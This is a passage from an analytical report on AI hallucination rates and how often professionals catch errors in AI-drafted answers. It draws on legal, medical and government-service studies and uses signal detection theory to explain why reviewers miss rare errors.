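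The grading also shows that people can disagree about whether an answer is wrong. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the responses using only the written criteria and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time, even though the graders had legal training, clear definitions and no client waiting. Some of the errors a firm counts as missed may be disagreements of this kind.

The study is now mainly useful as history. It came out in a journal in 2025 but tested products from early 2024, and Westlaw's seemed to run on GPT-4. For that reason, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a website for law librarians and legal researchers, advises reading the results with caution. The types of error are likely to stay relevant longer than the percentages, because a better model still can't use a document that the search didn't find.

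*VLAIR* (2025), a newer evaluation by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, reports more encouraging numbers. It tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions and compared them with lawyers doing the research by traditional means. To pass on accuracy, a response had to be substantively correct and contain no incorrect elements.

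LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of each other. Alexi's press release on Business Wire puts Alexi's accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%. Alexi was therefore wrong in some respect on about one question in five, which leaves plenty for a reviewer to find. But the lawyers were wrong more often, so a reviewer who redoes the research and reaches a different answer may be the one who is wrong.

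The AI products had more trouble when a question covered several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. That fits the Stanford finding that hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time. The market leaders were missing from the Vals study, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so it doesn't show how far the products in the Stanford study have improved. Because the two studies tested different products on different questions, the gap between their results is a poor measure of progress.

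Some current benchmarks score whole tasks instead of single answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists two that resemble client services work. In one, AI agents search a large collection of documents to resolve requests from a bank's customers. The other covers legal work and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. This rule suits client work, where a wrong deadline is a serious error even if the rest of the document is correct.

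### GOV.UK Chat's answers

More recently, GOV.UK Chat, a working public service system, reached 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% at the Government Digital Service's first benchmark. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Failed answers often address only part of the question.

GOV.UK Chat's 10% is hard to compare with the Stanford researchers' 17% for Lexis+ AI, because the 10% includes partial answers, many of which they would have counted as correct. A firm comparing two suppliers' error rates should first ask how each supplier counts answers that are true but incomplete.

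Users asked 2,670 questions during the app pilot. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions, all of which were in scope. According to the transparency record, an AI model in the team's evaluations scores each answer for relevance, groundedness, factual precision and factual recall, while people assess accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction. Government Digital Service doesn't say how many of the 1,338 answers people scored themselves, how many passed, or whether the 90% comes from this set.

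Factual recall is the share of the necessary facts that an answer includes, so it should reveal omissions. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that are right. If an answer needs four facts and gives only three, all correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. To calculate recall, somebody has to decide beforehand which facts are necessary, and the GOV.UK team does this by pairing test questions with an "ideal answer". A reviewer of a live draft has no ideal answer to compare it with, so a test can detect omissions that the same person would miss at work.

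Ideal answers also go out of date. The Open Data Institute (ODI) plans to regularly update CitizenQuery-UK, the benchmark it released for testing language models on questions about government services. Without updates, a test could mark a model down for giving the current benefit rate.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions and leaves the other 12% unanswered. If the 90% accuracy applies to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90) and about 9% get an inaccurate one. People who get no answer at least know they have to look elsewhere.

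Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the live service performed at the same level as the pilot across more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet release in March. At 90% accuracy, up to about 1,500 of the answers could be inaccurate.

### Guessing instead of declining

How often a system guesses depends partly on its model, and current models differ enormously. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. It calls this the "hallucination rate":

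wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The test measures how well models answer from what they learned in training, with no documents to consult, so its results are not error rates for retrieval systems.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50% at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A model's rate can also depend on its effort setting. Carbon's drops to 4% at medium effort.

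A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a knowledgeable model can guess often and still make few mistakes overall. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining these figures gives the approximate results for four models:

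| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable, Anthropic's newer model, is slightly more likely than Opus to guess when it lacks the answer, but it is wrong less often because it has the answer more often. Argon is almost never wrong, but it fails to give a full answer to half the questions. Of the questions each model does answer, Fable gets about 13% wrong and Argon about 4%, which is the useful comparison for a reviewer. A firm that used Argon would have fewer errors to catch, but its staff would have to answer far more questions themselves.

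Retrieval could change this ranking. A model with little knowledge of its own can take the answer from the right document, and instructions to use only the supplied passages may reduce guessing. But when the search fails, the model again either declines to answer or fills the gap from memory. A bank can test its own system with questions that the bank's documents don't answer, and count how often it declines.

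## How often do professionals catch errors in AI drafts?

Measured catch rates range from about 20%, for inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions about mammograms, to about 90%, for transcriptionists correcting medical dictation. Neither group was checking retrieval-based answers for clients, and banks, law firms and advice charities don't seem to have published catch rates for that work.

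Such figures are scarce because *h* takes work to calculate. A researcher has to know which drafts were wrong before review, then check what the reviewer did with each one. Most studies instead count the faults that reviewers report or the words they change, which leaves out any error that nobody noticed.

### Replies to patients

The largest body of evidence on professionals checking AI drafts comes from American hospitals. A patient sends a message through the hospital's website, a language model drafts a reply, and a clinician edits it or writes one from scratch. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies of such drafts. Seven took place in working hospital systems and sixteen were simulations. Only two studies, both simulations, used retrieval.

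*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. That suggests the drafts had plenty of faults, but some of the edits must have been a matter of taste. The studies measured accuracy, empathy, length, time, and how often clinicians used the drafts, but none of the measures in the review is the share of errors that clinicians caught.

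Low use of the drafts is just as hard to interpret. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff in nine clinics at the University of Colorado's health system used 12% of the 21,323 drafts they were given. Not all of the other 88% were errors that somebody caught, since a clinician may skip a draft because it is long-winded or because typing "yes, that's fine" is quicker. One draft told a patient with a runny nose about a possible spinal fluid leak, which might have been relevant in a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't in this one.

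The Colorado clinicians were wary of the tool. Only 12 of the 43 doctors and advanced practitioners who answered a survey agreed that it carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 8 of the 12 nurses. The clinicians' reluctance to use the drafts protected patients, because errors in unused drafts didn't reach them. But a firm that buys AI to save time will want its staff to use far more than 12% of the drafts, so it can't count on the same protection.

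*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found higher use across 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The system put details from the patient's chart into the model's prompt but did not search a document collection. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, then usually discarded most of it. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording in only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, and in those they typically kept most of it.

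The researchers didn't check the drafts or the sent replies for errors, so they are generous in taking these results as a sign of safe use. A doctor who keeps 86% of a draft may have corrected a wrong dose or left it in.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the reviewers in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*. They had GPT-4 write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited these for realism. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each, without retrieval. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words and then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

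The oncologists completed 156 ratings, with some drafts rated by two oncologists. In 11 ratings (7.1%), they judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. The study doesn't report how many of these drafts were safe after editing, so a catch rate can't be calculated.

The oncologists changed little when they edited GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. When they wrote without a draft, the oncologists were more likely to tell patients to come in or to say what they would do next. The drafts did this less often, and the edited replies were similar in content to the drafts. Doctors who would have given an instruction on their own often seem not to have added it when the draft left it out.

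Not every missing instruction was an error, though. The doctors agreed so little about what to put in their own replies (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect) that there was no clear standard for judging the edited ones. Their kappa rose to 0.52 when they had drafts to edit. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. The drafts may also have reminded all six doctors of the same useful advice.

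Drafts have improved since these studies. In October 2026, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from Epic, the records system used in the Colorado and Dutch studies, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Two systems that the hospital managed itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit those drafts less. Today's clinicians would probably keep more of a draft than those in the earlier pilots did, but Cao and colleagues didn't test whether they would catch more of its errors.

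### The notes that nobody edited

In 2024, University of California, Davis Health ran a two-month pilot of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. As with Morgan Stanley's Debrief, the reviewer had been in the conversation, and the AI worked from what it heard instead of searching documents. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

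The physicians scored each fault from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found serious faults, scored 4 or 5. One draft included advice to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not given. Another incorrectly described a patient as having diabetes. Smaller faults were common, with information missing from 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%.

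The scribe's supplier separately measured how much physicians had changed 960 of the notes, and found that they had left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. In the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), an analyst who writes for a medical billing firm, takes this as a sign that doctors stop checking a tool that is usually right. Doctors may well do so, but we can't tell from the 14.9%.

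Physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. If the 960 notes were of similar quality, about 650 needed no correction. Physicians left only 143 unedited, which suggests they edited hundreds of notes that had nothing wrong with them, presumably to suit their own style.

At the 5.3% rate, about 51 of the 960 notes would have contained a serious error. If physicians had chosen which notes to leave unedited at random, about eight of those errors would have gone through in unedited notes. If they had read every note and left only the good ones unedited, none would have. In the worst case, all 51 would have been among the 143 unedited notes. We can't tell from the pilot which of these happened, because the ratings and the editing figures come from different samples that Taylor and colleagues didn't match note by note. An edit also doesn't show that the physician caught the error,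 since the aspirin may still be in the edited note.

The 5.3%, like the Money Advice Trust's figures, counts only the errors that reviewers noticed. Even with matched samples, calculating a catch rate would require an independent auditor to find the errors they missed.

Even then, the number of errors found depends on the auditor. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to audit 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Changing only the AI reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instructions, one family of models found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes and another in 27.8%.

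An auditor's strictness can halve or double a catch rate. Suppose doctors correct 20 wrong notes in every 100. If an auditor finds 28 wrong notes, including those 20, the doctors' catch rate is 71%. If a stricter auditor finds 55, the rate is 36%, even though the doctors corrected the same 20 notes.

### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting the errors themselves. The clearest trial of this kind tested radiologists, using advice that did not come from a language model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust,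 and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

A catch here means that the radiologist gave the correct category despite a wrong suggestion. A false alarm means that the radiologist changed a correct suggestion. The review gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly after right and wrong suggestions, from which both rates follow:

| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions changed |
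|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The inexperienced radiologists disagreed with the "AI" quite often, but it did no good. They corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they spoiled right ones, which makes their review a rubber stamp by the definition used earlier. The table slightly understates how often they noticed errors, because it doesn't count cases where a radiologist sensed a problem but chose another wrong category. The very experienced group did much better but still missed more than half the errors.

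Doctors did less badly with advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the rest.

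The physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points. These figures cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap would be twice as large on the cases with wrong advice. The physicians would then have been right in about 62% of those cases, or about 54% using the adjusted gap.

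That estimate is rough, and it probably overstates how often the physicians caught errors. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Those who didn't consult it but reached the right diagnosis still count as successes, even though they had no draft to check.

A later trial used nearly the same design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. So physicians can catch at least some of the errors they would otherwise miss.

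Other studies have similar but less precise results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, read a model's output and tried again. When the output was biased, their second answer was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The statistical estimate behind this is extremely uncertain (the odds ratio could be anything from 6 to nearly 6,000), so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

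These trials all involve health professionals. Comparable ones with lawyers, accountants, bankers or support agents are hard to find.

### Consultants on a task the AI couldn't do

The experiment closest to client services took place at Boston Consulting Group, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants tasks typical of their work. Lijo recounts that consultants who used the AI model were 25% faster on tasks that suited it. The researchers also included a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they knew the model handled badly. Consultants who used the model finished this task faster too, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it.

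The 19 points compare consultants who used the model as they worked with consultants who had no AI. Some of those with the model must have spotted its mistakes, but on balance, for every 100 of them, 19 more got the answer wrong than would have on their own. The figure isn't a catch rate, because it measures this net effect and the consultants weren't approving a finished draft.

It was also designed as a worst case, since a firm's AI won't get every question wrong. But neither the firm nor its reviewers know in advance which ones it will get wrong, and Mrs Hale's question about her savings account looks ordinary.

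An earlier study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

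Most of those experiments predate current language models, but a trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians gave a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared physicians who could use the model with physicians who had only their usual resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with it must have ignored or overruled a lot of good advice. A reviewer who did the same would often flag correct work as wrong.

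If this carries over to the bank, a savings specialist who is more accurate than the AI about the terms should improve its drafts, but a trainee who is less accurate than the AI might make them worse.

### Where review did improve the work

The best results come from medical dictation, in which software turns a doctor's speech into text, a professional transcriptionist corrects it, and the doctor signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study, counted the errors at each stage. Most were slips in ordinary English. The errors in clinical information, such as drugs, diagnoses and test results, are closer to the kind that matter to a client:

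| Errors in clinical information | 75 discharge summaries | 83 office notes |
|---|---|---|
| In the software's draft | 578 | 347 |
| After the transcriptionist | 62 | 20 |
| After the doctor signed | 49 | 9 |

The transcriptionists removed 89% of these errors from the discharge summaries and 94% from the office notes. The doctors then removed 21% and 55% of what was left. These are net figures, since a reviewer can also add errors. The transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, so the doctors' lower rates don't mean they were worse at checking. A second check still helped, but much less than you would expect from how well the same check works on a fresh draft.

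*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those percentages match 138 and 17 of the 217 notes in the 2018 study, so they probably describe the same data, counted by note, and shouldn't be treated as a separate result. By that count, about 88% of the notes that started with a clinically significant error had none when the doctor signed.

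Transcriptionists have a big advantage over most reviewers of AI drafts because they can play the recording. Every wrong word differs from something they can hear, so they can catch a wrong dose even if the draft looks plausible and they don't know whether the dose makes medical sense.

Experts also do well when they know the answer themselves. In one study in the systematic review by Hu and colleagues, 13 retina specialists judged answers to 21 typical patient questions. The answers came from specialists, AI models, or specialists working with GPT-4. The best ratings for quality went to the specialists working with GPT-4. The study did not count how many AI errors those specialists removed, but if they had approved drafts without thought, their answers should have been no better than the AI's.

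Clinicians' edits to AI drafts also include real corrections. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that they frequently revise names, medication doses and test details, and do a lot of reorganising and trimming. The study looked at the edits but not at the errors that remained, so it shows that review catches some errors but not what share of them.

The best evidence on AI with retrieval comes from law students. In an earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 without retrieval made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then gave upper-level students six legal tasks. Some used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, some used OpenAI's reasoning model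 o1-preview without retrieval, and some worked without AI.

Students who used either AI product generally did better work. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine, reports that the quality was "considerably better" on four of the six tasks, though not in drafting a contract. Some of the work done with o1-preview contained invented facts and cases. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many of these as students who used no AI, so any the tool introduced were too few to noticeably raise the total.

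Either the students caught the tool's fabrications or the tool produced very few. The published results don't show which, though either would be good for a client. But the tool's effect on accuracy was mixed, so the answers weren't reliably right even though they contained no extra fabrications.

### Which of these figures apply to client services?

Only the dictation study and the two trials with planted errors allow an estimate of the catch rate. The table includes the other studies because they resemble client work in some respect.

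| Study | Reviewers | Professionals? | Retrieval? | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Yes | No | 20%, 25% and 46%, rising with experience |
| Diagnoses, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 22 physicians given planted errors | Yes | No | Roughly 54–62%, estimated from group averages |
| Dictation, in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* | Transcriptionists | Yes | No | 91% of errors in clinical information |
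| The same documents, at signing | Doctors | Yes | No | 29% of the errors that remained |
| Patient messages, Chen and colleagues | 6 oncologists | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Clinic notes, Taylor and colleagues | 31 physicians | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Consulting task, in Lijo | Boston Consulting Group consultants | Yes | No | Not measured; right 19 points less often than without AI |
| Legal tasks, Schwarcz and colleagues | Law students | No | Yes | Not measured; about as many inventions as without AI |

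No row in the table combines professionals, retrieval and a measured catch rate, so a firm can't look up its own figure. The trials also differ from client work in ways that could push the rate up or down. In the mammogram trial, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half the cases had errors in the advice. A reviewer at a bank might see one wrong draft in twenty, and may find it harder to stay alert when errors are that rare. But a bank reviewer can ask a colleague or call the client, which the radiologists and physicians couldn't do.

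The type of error probably matters more than the profession. When a draft misstates a clause, a reviewer who opens the source can check the draft against the correct wording, as a transcriptionist can with a recording, so a high catch rate seems achievable. When the draft accurately quotes the wrong year's terms, opening the source only makes the mistake look correct. The reviewer has to work out the right answer independently, as the radiologists had to, and their results were much worse.

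Omissions may be even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, treats the catch rate as the most critical figure for human review. But it argues that checking the output can't reveal a missing authority, even in principle, and that the only way to find one is to redo the research. This is slightly overstated, since a specialist may remember the missing case.

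A single catch rate can hide these differences. Suppose 100 of the bank's 2,000 drafts are wrong. Fifty misstate a clause, and the reviewers catch 90% of those. The other fifty quote the wrong terms, and the reviewers catch 20%. The overall catch rate is 55%, but of the 45 wrong answers that reach clients, 40 quote the wrong terms, as Mrs Hale's did.

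## Why do competent reviewers miss errors?

A savings specialist may know that the 2024 terms still govern Mrs Hale's account, yet open clause 14 and approve the £49 anyway. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The term describes the mistake but not its cause, and the cause matters because a specialist who has just read forty good drafts in a row has a different problem from one who has ninety seconds for each draft.

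### When errors are rare

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors just because errors are rarer, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. In a simple model, each draft leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion, *x*. Suspicion averages 0 for right drafts and 2 for wrong ones, and for each kind it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the reviewer's ability, so here d′ = 2. This reviewer is fairly good and, shown a right draft and a wrong one side by side, would pick out the wrong one 92% of the time.

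But drafts arrive one at a time and the two curves overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold of suspicion above which to flag. The best threshold follows in four steps:

1. A suspicion of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one.
2. As before, the reviewer should flag when that ratio reaches β, which is (1 − *q*)/*q* if misses and false alarms matter equally.
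3. Solving for *x* gives a threshold of 1 + ln(β)/2.
4. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts above the threshold, which is Φ(2 − threshold). Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

If 20% of drafts are wrong, β is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is 1 + 1.386/2 = 1.69, and the catch rate is Φ(0.31), or 62%. If the bank buys a better model and only 2% of drafts are wrong, β rises to 0.98/0.02 = 49. The threshold becomes 1 + 3.892/2 = 2.95, and the catch rate falls to Φ(−0.95), or 17%.

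Making misses costlier moves the threshold back, because it divides β by the relative cost:

| Wrong drafts | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | β | Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers sent per 2,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 4 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 152 |
| 2% | Equal | 49 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 33 |
| 2% | 12.25 times | 4 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 15 |
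| 2% | 49 times | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 6 |

The reviewer is equally able in every row. When the catch rate drops from 62% to 17%, the staff are still following the best rule for equal stakes, and clients are receiving far fewer wrong answers. A manager who saw that drop might wrongly conclude that the staff had become careless.

The assumption of equal stakes is probably wrong for a bank, though. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a miss means Mrs Hale pays £50 more than she expected and the bank gets a complaint. If the reviewer flagged drafts more readily, as in the last row, they would flag about 311 correct drafts to catch 34 wrong ones.

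People searching for rare objects behave roughly as the theory predicts, but less extremely. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reports an illustration that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe drew from his laboratory experiments. If a stack of 40 X-rays includes 20 bags with weapons, a typical searcher misses about four of them, but if the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine. A searcher with d′ = 2 who followed the equal-stakes rule would go from about three misses to about seventeen, so people seem to raise their threshold less than the rule recommends. Some of the misses may also be slips, since someone who keeps answering "nothing there" can start to answer before they have finished looking.

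A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one specific sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. Searchers can be much worse at spotting such rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also got less practice with the rarest items, so some of the gap may come from not recognising them.

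If 2% of a bank's drafts are wrong and the errors are split evenly among a dozen kinds, each kind appears in about one draft in 600. The specialist who approves Mrs Hale's £49 may not have seen an error involving superseded terms for weeks.

Reviewers may also find it hard to lower the threshold by willpower. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over it, and that reminding yourself that a rare target is important does little good. He suggests that rarity may account for about half of the breast cancers that radiologists miss. If he is right, a memo telling reviewers that errors are expensive won't be enough to lower their threshold.

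### When the draft comes first

Reviewers who work out the fee before reading the draft can compare the two figures. If they read the draft first, they start with its answer in mind and have to find a reason to doubt it. To measure how much harm a wrong answer does, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who see no answer.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, who were laboratory volunteers and online workers. Each person tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

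Participants with AI could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. It did not retrieve documents. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and usually did what it told them:

| Experiment and condition | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Solved the puzzle without AI |
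|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or bonus | 93% | 80% | 46% |
| 2: no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | 33% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% |

The two middle columns cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Many people who followed its wrong answer would have given the same answer on their own, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The first experiment gives a fairer measure because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to have access to the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

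A wrong AI therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those on which people ignored it. If the whole loss came from the 53% of cases in which people consulted it, roughly 27 of every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot led to an error that the person would have avoided alone.

The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those who didn't. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and less common among those who scored higher on a reasoning test.

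These participants had no sources to open, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more opportunity to check. They studied how people can oversee AI systems with more knowledge than they have, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and few participants could have answered them from what they already knew.

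In the first study, 192 online workers answered four questions each, talked to a chatbot about them and then revised their answers. The chatbot was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall, although it seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong.

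The task in the second study was closer to a reviewer's job. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI, and recorded their screens. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to research. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

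Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The results are consistent with that, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that evidence law is hard. Separating the two would have required a large group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer, but only ten people worked without AI.

Checking the source could strengthen a wrong belief about Mrs Hale's fee. The specialist reads "90 days' interest" in the draft, opens clause 14 and finds the same figure. She now feels that two sources agree, but the figure in the draft came from clause 14.

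### When the draft reads well

Colleagues' clumsy letters are often written in a hurry, so reviewers learn to treat poor writing as a warning. A language model writes the wrong fee as smoothly as the right one, so reviewers lose that clue. In signal detection terms, fluent drafts probably lower d′, the reviewer's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, though the reviewer may be as willing as ever to flag an error.

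Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers make people less vigilant, but they didn't test this because they never compared a fluent chatbot with a clumsy one. In their third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. Wrong answers therefore don't seem to have made people more suspicious, but badly written wrong answers might not have either.

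Fluent writing is a plausible cause of missed errors, but nobody seems to know how large its effect is. A clean test would put the same wrong fee into a polished draft and a rough one, and give each to half the reviewers. Experiments like this with AI drafts are hard to find.

### When time is short

In the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had as long as they wanted. The rushed group followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as the others did, but they were worse at finding the right answer once they had rejected the wrong one. Across the three experiments, time pressure cut the share of wrong AI answers that people corrected to 6%, a drop of about 12 points. It raised the share that they replaced with another wrong answer to 14%, an increase of about 8 points.

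A rushed reviewer at the bank might likewise sense that the £49 fee is wrong and change it to another wrong amount. If the bank counts edits, the change will look like a caught error.

Relying on the chatbot under time pressure was often a reasonable choice in the experiment. Regular users solved 71% of the puzzles the chatbot got right, while people with 30 seconds and no AI solved 33%. Regular users solved only 12% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong.

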